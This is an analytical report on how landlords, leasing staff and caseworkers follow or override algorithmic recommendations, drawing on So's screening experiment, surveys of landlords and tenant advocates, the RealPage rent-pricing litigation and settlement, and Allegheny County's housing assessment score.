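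The result also bears on a proposal from the Arroyo case that CoreLogic attach the underlying records to every unfavorable report. Reviewers need those records to check a decision, but So's landlords mostly didn't use them in the applicant's favor. Seeing the records barely changed how often they accepted mid-risk applicants (72 percent with the records, 74 percent with only the flag). For high-risk applicants, the acceptance rate fell from 73 percent with only the flag to 60 percent with the records, presumably because some landlords had imagined something milder than a felony.

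### Was it automation bias?

So interprets the lower acceptance rates in the scored format as automation bias, specifically commission errors. His best evidence is the mid-risk applicants, who included people whose eviction cases had been dismissed. Landlords who saw a "mid" label could open the details with one click, but they still accepted fewer mid-risk applicants than landlords who saw the details without a label.

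However, no label in the experiment was deliberately wrong. "High" always meant an eviction order or a serious criminal record, and "mid" always meant something less serious, so a landlord who became more cautious on seeing "high" had learned something true about the applicant. The score may even have helped landlords tell the records apart. When the labels were visible, they accepted 65 percent of applicants with eviction filings and 42 percent of those with eviction orders, a far larger gap than when they had the details alone. One can fairly criticize So's scoring rule for labeling a dismissed case "mid", but the experiment has no independent measure, such as whether the tenant later paid the rent, that could show any particular refusal was a mistake.

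The two formats also differed in more than the score. Landlords with the detail-only format had the records in front of them, whereas those with the scored format had to click to open them. The article does not report how many clicked, and those who did not never saw the contrary information. A leasing manager would address that differently from a failure to weigh information already seen, for instance by putting the court record on the same page as the score. The experiment did not test a format with both on one page, which would have isolated the effect of the score.

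He also never directly tested the scored format against the detail-only one. He tested each against the flag-only format and found a statistically significant effect for mid-risk applicants with the score but not with the detail. That does not establish that the score and the detail had different effects, since one estimate can fall just inside the threshold for significance and another just outside it. The estimate for the score, 0.346, is well within So's range for the detail, 0.209 to 1.472. Rough calculations from his separate models, again assuming one format per landlord, put the difference between the two formats at nine or ten points for both kinds of mid-risk record. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The 21-point difference for high-risk applicants is more convincing, but following the label is easiest to defend for those applicants.

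So's experiment is therefore decent evidence that a displayed score changes landlords' decisions, but only suggestive evidence that it leads them into error. To test whether landlords follow wrong scores, a researcher would have to show them some, such as a "high" label on a case the court had plainly dismissed, and compare their decisions with those of landlords who saw the same case unlabeled. Researchers have run such tests in other occupations.

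### Small landlords and employed leasing staff

Eighty-seven percent of So's participants managed ten units or fewer, and only about ten people managed more than 50. He therefore applies his results mainly to small landlords. He expects large landlords to depend on scores even more, because they lack the resources to assess every applicant individually. His own data cannot confirm this, but the American Sociological Association's *Study Explores the Role of Landlords in Housing Discrimination* offers some support. It describes interviews with 157 landlords, in which professional landlords tended to rely on screening algorithms.

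Leasing staff handle more units than small landlords, and they also have different incentives and less discretion. An owner who accepts a bad tenant loses her own money, and she can change her criteria whenever she likes. An employee applies someone else's criteria, may earn a commission for filling the apartment, and may have to justify an override to a manager. The commission would encourage her to accept a flagged applicant, while having to justify the override would discourage her, so it is hard to guess whether a score would influence her more or less than it influenced the landlords in So's experiment.

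The working conditions differ too. Four out of five applicants in the experiment had a criminal or eviction record, while WinnResidential's settings flagged 2.2 percent of its applicants in 2018. An employee who rarely sees a flag might examine it more closely, or might treat it as an obvious reason to refuse the applicant. The landlords in So's experiment also had no vacancy to fill, no other applicants to compare and no letter from the applicant explaining what had happened, and their decisions had no consequences.

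As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the experiment, and no published experiment on how employed leasing staff respond to a displayed score. The closest follow-up is a conference abstract, *Racial Inequality in Rental Markets* (2025). Its preliminary findings, from an online survey experiment, suggest that explicit racial bias may decrease when people see a screening score, although the scores draw on information closely correlated with race. The abstract does not describe the participants or give any figures. If the finding holds up, it complicates So's account, because a score could make landlords less biased against individual applicants while still leading them to exclude more people with records.

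Large experiments on property managers are feasible. For *Enforcement Risk and Screening in Rental Markets*, researchers sent more than 25,000 inquiries to property managers across the United States and found that the managers shifted their replies from African American to white applicants while eviction moratoria were in force. But the experiment measured replies to initial inquiries, before managers had any screening reports to read.

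## Surveys and interviews: how landlords and managers use screening recommendations

So's experiment measured what landlords did with simulated reports. Evidence on real applications comes mainly from landlords' accounts of their own behavior and from the accounts of tenants' lawyers, and both groups see only part of the process.

### What California landlords said they do

TechEquity worked with So and a market research firm on its 2024 survey. The firm collected answers from 407 landlords and 1,106 renters in California between January 18 and February 5. Of the landlords, 57 percent had one to four units.

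Almost two-thirds of the landlords received a score, a recommendation or both. TechEquity also reports that 38 percent did not receive the applicant's underlying records. That figure combines the 28 percent who chose only the answer about recommendations and the 10 percent who chose only the one about risk scores. It is probably too high, because the option for underlying records read "Provides tenant's reports (credit, criminal, etc.) only". A landlord who received full records and a recommendation could reasonably have skipped that option because of the word "only".

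The survey then asked landlords who received scores or recommendations how they used them in the final decision. Thirty-seven percent chose "Follow the recommendation/score", and 60 percent said they weighed the result against the rest of the applicant's file before deciding for themselves. The only other option was "Other". The claim that over a third of landlords follow screening companies "without additional discretion" is based on the 37 percent, but the quoted words are TechEquity's interpretation and were not part of the answer. A landlord who reads the whole file, agrees with the recommendation and acts on it might choose the first answer, while one who glances at the applicant's income and then does what the software recommends might choose the second.

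It is also unclear how many of these landlords received a score. TechEquity's breakdown by size implies that the 37 percent are 150 of all 407 landlords. Nearly everyone seems to have answered the question, although a third had said that they received only the underlying records. More than a hundred landlords therefore apparently described how they use scores or recommendations they don't receive. Among landlords who do receive them, the share who follow them could be well above or well below 37 percent.

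TechEquity multiplies the 37 percent by California's 5.9 million renter households and suggests that as many as 2.2 million of them could face screening that violates the Fair Housing Act. The estimate is unsound because it treats a share of landlords as a share of households, although large landlords house many more people than small ones. Also, following a recommendation does not in itself break the law.

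Asked about their own criteria, 58 percent of landlords said they would deny an applicant who did not meet their eviction requirements, while 22 percent would look at the applicant's other characteristics and 20 percent would ask for a higher deposit. Fewer would deny an applicant over debt (49 percent) or income (39 percent). At least one landlord in six must have said both that they individually review recommendations and that they would deny anyone who failed their eviction requirements. These landlords seem to stop reviewing applicants individually when their own rule applies.

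The renters could add little because most did not know which company had screened them. When asked to name the screening company, 76 percent named their landlord or property manager, and only 3 percent named a screening company.

### What tenants' advocates see

In April 2023 the National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that works on behalf of low-income consumers, surveyed people who help renters. It received 253 responses from 35 states and Washington, DC. Legal services and nonprofit attorneys submitted 69 percent of them, and most of the rest came from housing counselors, private attorneys and other advocates. *Digital Denials* (Wu, Nelson and Kuehnhoff, 2023) reports the answers about private landlords separately from those about providers of subsidized housing.

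| What advocates reported | Private landlords | Subsidized housing |
|---|---|---|
| They rarely or never look at the data behind a score or recommendation | 46% | 35% |
| They rarely or never consider hardship or other extenuating circumstances | 78% | 52% |
| They usually consider how an eviction case ended, without prompting | 4% | 15% |
| They usually consider how it ended, but only if an advocate intervenes | 26% | 46% |

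These are percentages of advocates, not of landlords. TechEquity confuses the two when it cites the survey as showing that private landlords "rarely (54%) or never (24%)" consider extenuating circumstances. If every advocate in a city deals with the same inflexible management company, all of them may report that landlords never consider such circumstances, even if dozens of other landlords do.

Advocates also see an unusual set of cases, because renters generally look for a lawyer after a denial. Lawyers rarely hear about applicants whose records a manager read and decided to overlook. They also seldom see whether an employee opens a report, so the 46 percent figure is largely an inference from how landlords behaved afterward. Between 82 and 124 of the 253 respondents skipped each question, and some who commented said they knew little about the issue.

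What advocates can observe well is how a leasing office responds when they send it a court order or a letter of explanation. One attorney in Louisiana wrote that housing providers there always adopt the recommendation, and that a manager looks at the report itself only when an applicant pushes back and asks for reconsideration. Sometimes the applicant can then request a "screening override" by supplying more information. If that is typical, reconsideration is often the first human review an application gets. (Advocates were pessimistic about disputes over wrong records, which landlords mostly ignored.)

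A few comments concern employed leasing staff, on whom direct evidence is scarce. An attorney in Texas had heard from landlords' representatives that their software showed them only a green "go" or a red "stop". A housing counselor in Oregon, who used to work for housing providers, wrote that those companies did not let property managers see the underlying data and discouraged applicants from appealing. An attorney in Virginia described management software in which staff could not set up a tenant's account until the screening program had accepted the applicant. An employee using such software could conclude that a rejection was wrong and have no way to act on that conclusion. These are individual reports, but they suggest that WinnResidential's restrictions on its on-site staff were not unique. However, at least one respondent, an attorney in Minnesota, wrote that most landlords in the cases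 the attorney saw did not request scores, and usually based their decisions on the underlying data even when a report included a credit score.

So's experiment left open whether landlords misunderstand eviction filings or understand them and object anyway. Advocates described both in their comments. Some wrote that landlords did not understand the reports and assumed any filing meant an eviction. Others, in North Carolina, Oregon, Arizona and Texas, described landlords who knew how the case had ended and still regarded the tenant as a problem, sometimes even though the tenant had won. A landlord who dislikes tenants who defend themselves in court would probably use a clearer report to reject more of them.

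### Fixed protocols and gut feelings

Eva Rosen, Philip Garboden and Jennifer Cossyleon studied why landlords screen tenants as they do. For their 2021 study, they interviewed 157 landlords and property managers in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington, DC, mostly in lower-cost markets, according to NLIHC's *Racial Stereotypes Pervade Tenant Screening Processes* (2021). Interviews are better suited to explaining landlords' reasons than to measuring how common those reasons are.

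In an interview for Local Housing Solutions' *How Do Landlords’ Screening Processes Discriminate Against Tenants?* (2024), Garboden described how a professionally managed building of, for example, 200 units screens applicants. Staff enter the applicant's credit score, income and other details into a computer, which determines whether the applicant is eligible, and the manager has little authority to overrule it. Companies set up the process this way partly for legal protection. Fair housing groups and agencies often check on large landlords, and a manager who makes an exception for one applicant may have to explain why she refused it to another.

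Landlords who owned only a few units mostly thought credit scores were useless for telling one low-income applicant from another, and trusted their own impressions. They looked at how applicants dressed, how quickly they returned the paperwork and how they dealt with their children. A sizable number, especially in Baltimore and Cleveland, visited applicants' current homes before deciding.

Reosti's *We Go Totally Subjective* (2020) draws on 46 interviews in Seattle with people from the rental industry, independent landlords, property managers, and renters with criminal records, evictions or damaged credit. It emphasizes the role of the rental market. Where apartments are scarce, a landlord with several acceptable applicants loses little by turning down the one whose file needs an explanation. Upturn (2023), an advocacy group, quotes a comment from Reosti's research that some companies like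 the software's red, yellow and green lights because "our people don't have to think. We don't want them to think." The remark is secondhand, since the speaker was reporting what landlords say, but it fits the Texas attorney's account of the green and red signals and SafeRent's advertising about eliminating judgment calls.

Duke Law (2025) describes a similar pattern in newer interviews. Small landlords showed some flexibility when a tenant could explain her history, whereas large companies listened but told her the explanation did not count. Most of the advocates who commented on size in the Law Center's survey agreed. But one in Virginia said advocacy works better at a large complex, because a small landlord has usually rented the house to someone else before a lawyer can get involved. The small landlord may then have no other apartment to offer.

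TechEquity's figures seem to suggest the opposite. Of the landlords with one to four units, 40 percent said they followed recommendations, compared with 33 percent of the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven, so there may be no real difference. If the gap is real, it does not necessarily contradict the interviews. A company that applies its own criteria might not describe this as following anyone's recommendation, while an owner with two apartments and no written criteria may have nothing else to follow. An owner in Baltimore who visits applicants at home may also have little in common with one in California who buys a report through a website, apart from the size of their business.

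Small landlords, who already have the authority to depart from a recommendation, therefore need to know what the records mean. Leasing staff at large companies may need to see the records and have permission to act on them.

In WHYY's *Philly tenants are fighting to limit AI in property management. Here’s why*, an official of the Pennsylvania Apartment Association said property managers were using AI to free employees for work that requires human judgment, including issues with screening applicants. A vice president at the HOW Group, which runs 25 apartment buildings in Philadelphia, said its software usually starts a task and a member of her team then takes over. The software answers prospective renters, reminds tenants of late rent and takes repair requests.

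These statements describe what companies intend, and neither includes the number of hours spent reading applicants' files. A company could also use the savings to employ fewer people, as tenant organizers in Philadelphia suspect. One tenant told WHYY that since her building began using AI software, nobody had returned her calls unless she went to the office during its new hours.

### The case against giving staff discretion

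Many housing providers would say they limit employees' discretion to prevent discrimination. An employee who is allowed to overrule the software might do so for a white applicant but not for a Black applicant with the same record. She might not notice the difference, because each exception will seem justified by something about the applicant. A fixed rule at least gives both applicants the same answer, and a regulator can read it.

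The interviews support this. A landlord who judges applicants by their clothes or their parenting can easily act on prejudice, and applicants often had to present themselves as exceptions to racial and ethnic stereotypes. Garboden, who is critical of both kinds of screening, thinks some algorithmic approaches do better than gut feelings when applicants have the same finances and differ only in race or sex. Upturn, which wants landlords to stop using most background records, also calls limits on their discretion a reasonable goal. Anyone who proposes more human review therefore has to explain why it would not bring back the kind of subjective judgments landlords made on home visits.

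A fixed rule also reflects the judgment of whoever writes it, including whether an eviction filing matters and for how long. Wu and colleagues quote the policy of a subsidized apartment complex in Greenville, South Carolina, which refuses any household with a member evicted in the past ten years, a longer period than it applies to most criminal activity. Because landlords file eviction cases against Black renters at higher rates, such a rule can exclude more Black applicants even if no one in the leasing office is biased. *Tenant Screening and Fair Housing in the Information Age*, Reosti's 2018 dissertation, concludes that criteria that look neutral can reshape, amplify or conceal existing discrimination.

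Fixed rules also exclude people whom the landlord has no business reason to refuse. In the Law Center's survey, 81 percent of responding advocates had seen an eviction record become a barrier even though the tenant had won the case, and 54 percent had seen the same happen with a criminal charge or conviction that was later dropped, dismissed or reversed. One attorney said that in North Carolina, a tenant who sues her landlord to get the utilities turned on ends up with a record of an "emergency possession" case, which looks like an eviction. A rule against anyone with an eviction record would exclude her.

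Credit scores cause a similar problem for renters with housing vouchers. The government pays most of their rent directly to the landlord, so past trouble with a credit card is weak evidence of whether the rent will arrive. Yet 65 percent of the advocates who answered had seen private landlords reject voucher holders over their credit scores.

However, some of these problems do not call for discretion. Some landlords in Rosen and Garboden's study had built algorithms that took the reliable voucher payments into account, and Rosen said these payments could reduce bias by race and gender. Upturn suggests that landlords could accept the first applicant whose income is enough to pay the rent, a rule as rigid as any knock-out rule but much more generous. When a rule predictably rejects the wrong people, changing it helps all of them, including those who would never think to ask for an exception.

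Individual review is most useful for problems that a rule cannot foresee or the software cannot read, such as a missing court outcome, another person's record attributed to the applicant, or a lawsuit over utilities filed under a misleading name. These are mostly factual questions that an employee can answer from documents without judging the applicant's character. Questions about hardship are harder because an employee has to decide whether a job loss or illness explains the missed rent and is now over, and some employees may be more easily persuaded than others.

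A provider can allow both kinds of review and still control them. It can publish its criteria, list the grounds on which staff may depart from a recommendation, say which documents count, and require a written reason for every override and every refused override. A supervisor can then compare the reasons across applicants and check, for example, whether staff accept a layoff as an explanation more readily from some groups than from others. This comparison matters more than the written record itself, because staff can easily invent reasons after the fact. Written reasons would also address the legal worry that Garboden describes. A manager who can point to a published ground and a court document is in a better position than one who made an exception because an applicant seemed nice.

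Philadelphia's Renters' Access Act of 2021 requires some of this. As an attorney there described it to the Law Center, landlords must give every applicant a list of uniform criteria. The criteria may not exclude everyone with an eviction history, or count eviction cases that are more than four years old or that ended without a judgment against the tenant. Landlords also may not decide solely on a credit score. For landlords elsewhere, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* (2026) recommends asking the applicant directly for judgment data whenever a report lists an eviction filing. This step is specific, takes little effort, and leaves little room for favoritism. The same passage also says that landlords should not deny housing over eviction history at all, which would make asking mostly unnecessary.

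There is little evidence on how bounded discretion works in practice. The best available comparison is between subsidized providers and private landlords in the Law Center's survey. Public housing authorities and some other subsidized providers must have written admission policies and disclose them, and advocates reported that subsidized providers looked at the underlying data and considered hardship more often than private landlords did. Written rules evidently don't prevent individual attention. But subsidized providers also have a public mission, and some must give rejected applicants a hearing, so the written policies may not explain the difference. The survey also did not measure whether subsidized providers' decisions were fairer by race.

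Private landlords may resist such requirements or not know about them. The Philadelphia attorney still saw many listings with no criteria or with illegal exclusions. In Cook County, Illinois, where landlords must assess applicants on other grounds before looking at criminal records, a fair housing advocate reported low compliance and poor understanding of the law. Reosti found that the housing shortage also hindered Seattle's efforts to regulate screening, because landlords had so many applicants to choose from.

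## The RealPage case: leasing staff and recommended rents

Court filings about another kind of rental software, which recommends rents, describe in detail what an employee has to do to reject a recommendation. Surveys and interviews reveal little about this. RealPage, which also owns the screening company On-Site, estimates that it has at least 80 percent of the market for such software. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022. The Justice Department and several states sued in 2024.

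The plaintiffs allege that landlords violated the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, by feeding confidential lease data into a shared system and letting it align their rents. How often staff followed the recommendations is part of the evidence that the software affected rents.

The most detailed account of the workflow is the Department of Justice's amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). It quotes RealPage's training materials, employees and customers, which makes it better evidence than an unsupported accusation. But the government's lawyers chose the quotations, and the complaint's allegations have not been tested at trial.

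### From recommendation to rent

Two RealPage products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, recommend a rent every day for each floor plan, such as a one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment. The software then prices individual apartments, adjusting for factors like the view or how long the apartment has been empty.

RealPage asks property managers to review its recommendations by 9:30 each morning. For each floor plan, managers can accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent, or enter a different one. They can accept several or all of the recommendations at once, but they have to reject them one at a time and write "specific business commentary" for each, even to keep the previous day's rent. RealPage tells managers that the reason must be something the model cannot take into account, such as nearby construction or renovations in the building, and that preferring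 another price is not enough.

The property manager's rejections and reasons go to a pricing adviser, who usually works for RealPage. The adviser approves the agreed rents within an hour and takes any dispute to the landlord's regional manager, who is typically the property manager's boss. A property manager who wants to cut a rent when the model recommends raising it can expect the adviser to escalate the dispute. One RealPage manager told customers in a training session that the advisers were part of a system of "checks and balances", and a customer agreed that it stopped property managers from acting on emotion. Some landlords use their own revenue managers instead of RealPage's advisers, but RealPage certifies them through a multiday course and a written exam.

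According to the department, one customer complained that the design pushed staff toward acceptance, "almost like we made it hard to do anything but." (The "we" suggests that a RealPage employee was paraphrasing the complaint.)

Renters in the class action alleged closer monitoring. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2023) summarizes their allegations, which the judge had to accept as true when deciding whether the case could proceed. The renters alleged that in late 2019 RealPage began tracking which of a customer's employees asked to depart from a recommendation. They also alleged that it held quarterly meetings with some customers' executives, where it estimated how much revenue the customer had lost by departing from its recommendations. If both allegations are true, a manager who overrode a recommendation could lose much more than the time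 she spent writing the reason.

### Automatic acceptance

The software can also accept its recommendations automatically, as long as the change in rent stays within set limits. The default limits are 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week, so the rent on a $2,000 apartment could change by $60 in a day without anyone at the property approving it. Landlords can change the limits or turn the feature off. They can also choose partial acceptance, which reduces a recommended 5 percent increase to 4 percent if the daily limit is 4 percent.

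RealPage's internal guidance for new customers was that automatic acceptance "should be confirmed as 'on'". Its training materials described a plan to build trust until customers let the feature run with very wide limits, "AKA--accept all recommendations." Advisers learned to persuade reluctant landlords to switch it on with limits of zero, so that it would accept nothing. They then only had to persuade the landlords to widen the limits.

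When automatic acceptance is on, the important human decision is where to set its limits, much as WinnResidential's was how to fill in CoreLogic's grid of criminal offenses. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, had standard settings for its daily and weekly limits and for the days of the week on which automatic acceptance ran, so its head office had largely decided how much a property manager's morning review would matter.

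### How often customers accepted

RealPage has responded to the lawsuits by saying that landlords set their own rents and are free to reject its recommendations. It took this position in June 2024, before the federal suit, as ABC News reported in *Justice Department accuses RealPage of violating antitrust laws*. It also said that customers accepted the recommendations less than half the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. The Justice Department's figures support that claim, but the renters alleged much higher acceptance rates.

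| Acceptance rate | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | Final floor plan rent within 1% of the recommendation; national average for new leases, January 2017 to June 2023 | Department of Justice |
| Nearly 60% | Final rent within 2.5% | Department of Justice |
| More than 85% | Final rent within 5% | Department of Justice |
| Less than 50% | Recommendations that customers accept | RealPage, in Bloomberg Government |
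| 80–90% or more | Acceptance that RealPage allegedly expected of its customers | Renters' complaint |
| 80–85% | Target that its advisers allegedly worked toward | Renters' complaint |
| 98–99% | Acceptance by certain student housing landlords | Student renters' complaint |

Most of the renters' figures are targets, and the court's summary of them does not define acceptance. The highest figure is the weakest because it comes from the student renters' complaint, which the judge dismissed in the same ruling that let the other renters' case proceed.

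The 1 percent definition is RealPage's own, and it can misclassify decisions in both directions. Suppose a floor plan rents for $2,000 and the software recommends $2,015. If a manager rejects the increase, writes her reason and keeps the old rent, her decision still counts as an acceptance because $2,000 is within 1 percent of the recommendation. If the software recommends $2,100 and she sets the rent at $2,070, she has adopted most of the increase, but her decision counts as a rejection because her rent is 1.4 percent below the recommendation.

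The department uses the wider bands to capture partial acceptances like the second one, but they also include more outright refusals. A manager who refuses to raise a rent from $2,000 to $2,060 is still within 5 percent of the recommendation, so the 85 percent figure may include many managers who did not follow the software at all. A better measure would be the share of the recommended change that reached the final rent, which is zero in this example and 70 percent in the previous one. None of the published rates separates the rents that a person accepted from those that the software accepted automatically.

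RealPage's reply also concerns its customers, who are landlords rather than property managers. A landlord can be free to reject a recommendation even when the manager who reviews it each morning has to justify rejecting it to the vendor and perhaps to her boss.

### Why staff accept

A manager may accept a recommended rent because she trusts the software too much, because the rent is a good one, because her employer rewards acceptance, or because disagreeing is too much work. All four produce a high acceptance rate, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of review.

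Effort probably explains many of the small cases. If a manager thinks a floor plan should rent for $10 less, she has to write a reason that the adviser will accept and may then have to defend it to her regional manager, all for a change that earns her nothing. She will often accept the recommendation even though she still thinks it is wrong, so training her about automation bias would not help. Letting her reject several recommendations at once might make her more likely to act on her own judgment.

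Her employer's incentives can have the same effect. Landlords who use RealPage's advisers agree to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, and to change leasing agents' commissions to "motivate sales behavior that is consistent with the objectives of revenue growth." An agent who earns a fixed amount for each lease has reason to want lower rents, since cheaper apartments fill faster. If her commission depends on revenue instead, she has less reason to ask for a lower rent, whatever she thinks of the model.

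The recommendations may also be good for landlords. RealPage told prospective customers that its data could help their properties outperform competitors by 2 to 7 percent. This is a sales claim, but if it is roughly right, a manager who follows the software is doing her job well. The plaintiffs allege that these gains came at renters' expense. A high acceptance rate could therefore reflect sound judgment by the landlord's standard and still be bad for renters.

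Automation bias is the hardest of the four to show, because an acceptance rate does not show when a manager had evidence against the recommendation. The department's figures offer some evidence against automation bias, since more than half of final rents differed from the recommendation by over 1 percent, despite the effort that rejection took. People who know the building and receive a recommendation every day evidently do disagree with it. However, the figures do not show whether the property manager or someone above her made the change.

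Asking for written reasons is sensible, and RealPage's rule that a reason should concern information the model doesn't have is a good test for an override. A second opinion can also catch a manager's whims. But managers need no reason to accept a bad recommendation, and the person who judges their reasons for rejecting one usually works for the company that sells the recommendations. A housing provider that made leasing staff justify only their departures from a screening recommendation would create the same imbalance.

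To separate these explanations, an economist would need to change how much effort it takes to reject a recommendation without changing the recommendations, for example by letting managers in some buildings reject them in bulk. If acceptance then fell mainly where managers disagreed by a few dollars, effort was probably the cause. If acceptance barely changed, the recommendations may have been good, or the managers may have trusted them too much. The economist would need an independent estimate of the right rent to tell which.

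### What the settlement changes

RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to settle in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). RealPage consented to the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) without a trial, a ruling on any issue of fact or law, or an admission. RealPage's lawyer complained of "misinformation" about the software and said that the software's use of landlords' data had led to lower rents, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025).

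Most of the terms restrict the use of competitors' data, but several affect overrides. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage may not prohibit or impede landlords from rejecting a recommended rent, and it may not require them to accept one or give them incentives to accept. Pricing advisers can continue their work but may not disclose other owners' confidential data. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four.

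The term on automatic acceptance is less clear. In one passage, the department writes that the feature must require each landlord to set its own limits, which would end default limits. In another, it writes only that landlords must be able to configure the feature individually. The department says they could already do this, so under the second version little would change.

The department also did not explain whether requiring a manager to give a written reason, or calling her boss, counts as impeding an override. The ban on incentives applies to RealPage, not to landlords, who may still order their managers to accept every recommendation or pay them bonuses for doing so. The settlement protects the landlord's discretion from the vendor, but it does little for an employee whose company wants her to follow the software.

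The settlement both restricts the data behind the recommendations and makes them easier to reject. Either change could affect the acceptance rate, so a later shift wouldn't clearly show whether the effort of rejecting recommendations had kept acceptance high.

### The cases in late 2026

Nine states are still suing RealPage in the North Carolina case. The judge refused to dismiss their claims around the end of September (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). Several of the landlords have settled, including Greystar, LivCor and, most recently, Willow Bridge (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*).

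In the renters' class action, the Tennessee court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October 15 filing cited by Strupp. Before the approval, Angeion Group told renters on its settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, that the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court had not decided who was right. Several state enforcers have appealed to the Sixth Circuit because the settlements could block their own claims for damages (Perlman, 2026, *States Back AGs' 6th Circ. Bid To Keep RealPage Rent Claims*). In the District of Columbia, a judge has canceled the jury trial set for March 2027 (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). None of these cases has yet produced a finding after trial on how staff used the software.

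In New Jersey, a landlord's habit of accepting recommended rents may help the case against it. A federal judge let the state proceed against RealPage and most of the landlords because the complaint alleged that all but one of them had largely ceded individual pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). In the CoreLogic case, which involved different law and a different stage of litigation, proof that WinnResidential never overrode a flag would probably have made no difference.

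Legislatures may have less room to act. A federal judge in Manhattan has blocked, for now, a New York law that bans building owners from using RealPage's platform to set residential rents. The judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to win its argument that the law regulates protected speech, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*.

### Setting a rent and judging an applicant

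A property manager can check a recommended rent more easily than a leasing agent can check a risk score. If the rent is too high, the apartment stays empty, and the manager can propose a lower one the next morning. An agent who turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have paid the rent. The manager can also set a rent between her own figure and the software's, while the decision on an applicant is mostly yes or no. An applicant may also have a court order or an explanation that changes the decision, so a person has to read it.

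Leasing staff might therefore reject screening recommendations less often than managers reject recommended rents, even if rejecting each took the same effort. It is unknown whether it does. The complaint is about pricing software, so it doesn't show that RealPage's screening products require written reasons or send disputes to a regional manager. A housing provider can test its own screening software by having an employee accept one recommendation and override another, then counting the steps and approvals each takes.

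## Allegheny County: workers who could depart from an algorithm's score

RealPage's acceptance figures do not show whether managers who followed a recommended rent had evidence against it. Two studies from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, come closer to showing this for other kinds of decisions. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) uses one algorithm to rank homeless people for housing and another to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Child-welfare hotline staff could depart from the score fairly freely, but staff who assessed homeless clients mostly could not.

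### Ranking homeless clients

In 2019 about 800 places opened up in the county's long-term housing programs, while staff assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). The county therefore has to choose whom to help first. Since August 2020 it has used the Allegheny Housing Assessment, or AHA, which scores each client from 1 to 10. A high score means the client faces more danger without housing and moves her up the list, whereas a high risk score on a tenant screening report counts against the applicant.

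Before the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), staff ranked clients using an interview about subjects such as drug use and self-harm. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the interview took 45 minutes and that earlier research had found it poorly validated and racially biased. The AHA instead uses county records on jail, courts, health care, child welfare and earlier homelessness. It does not use race as an input.

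The original version combined three models that estimated the client's chances of going to jail, having an inpatient mental health stay, or visiting an emergency room at least four times within a year. Each model produced a score from 1 to 20. The software converted the three scores to points, added them up and sorted the totals into ten groups.

Clients cannot opt out of the score. After scoring a client, staff check which programs she is eligible for, considering chronic homelessness, disability and military service, and put her on the matching waiting lists. Cheng and colleagues stress that strict eligibility rules limit a worker's ability to change a client's place on a list. Allegheny County DHS describes somewhat more room for judgment. Staff can ask for a case conference if the score does not fit what the client has told them, and a coordinator is responsible for each referral. But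 the coordinator normally fills vacancies from the top of the list. There is no published count of how often a conference changed the order.

### The questionnaire for clients with thin records

County records can make a client look safer than she is. If she spent the past five years in Ohio and visited emergency rooms there every month, none of those visits would count toward her score. The county has an alternative questionnaire for such clients, Alt-AHA, made up of the old interview questions that best predicted the three outcomes.

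Staff must use it in four situations:

- The county has held an identification number for the client for less than 90 days, which produces a low "data quality indicator".
- She moved to the county within the past 90 days.
- She has not lived there consistently.
- She is fleeing domestic violence and may have been unable to use services.

Staff sometimes use the questionnaire in other cases too, and they always have to record why. The software still computes the ordinary score, and the higher of the two scores applies.

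Under this rule, the questionnaire can help a client but never hurt her. Cheng and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between the two scores among clients who had both. If two unrelated scores were each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, one alone would average 5.5, but the higher of the two would average 7.15. Real scores are not so evenly spread. A client whose records are missing deserves the correction, but a client with complete records also gets a second chance at a high score if a worker decides to ask the questions. Deciding whether to ask them was probably the workers' most useful power.

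The county expected to lack enough data in about 5 percent of cases. In the first 19 months, staff used the questionnaire in 18 percent of the assessments that Cheng and colleagues studied (399 of 2,219). Their sample covered only Black and white single adults, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but use of the manual route was evidently not rare.

### Why the racial gap in services remained

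Cheng and colleagues compared 6,542 assessments from January 2018 to March 2022, about two-thirds of which predated the AHA. For those earlier assessments, they calculated the AHA score each client would have received. They counted clients as served if they enrolled with a housing provider, which did not guarantee that they moved into a home.

Services followed the new score much more closely once the county began using it. The researchers adjusted for eligibility and found that the score had made almost no difference to a client's chance of being served before then. Afterward, each extra point raised the odds of being served by about 35 percent, as calculated from their regression for clients assessed without the questionnaire. This is expected when a county sorts its waiting list by a score. It is not evidence of automation bias, because a worker who distrusted the score could do little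 about it.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Served, before the AHA | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Served, after the AHA | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Assessed with the questionnaire | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Questionnaire score counted | 8.0% | 20.7% |
| Served, among those assessed with the questionnaire | 15.4% | 30.0% |

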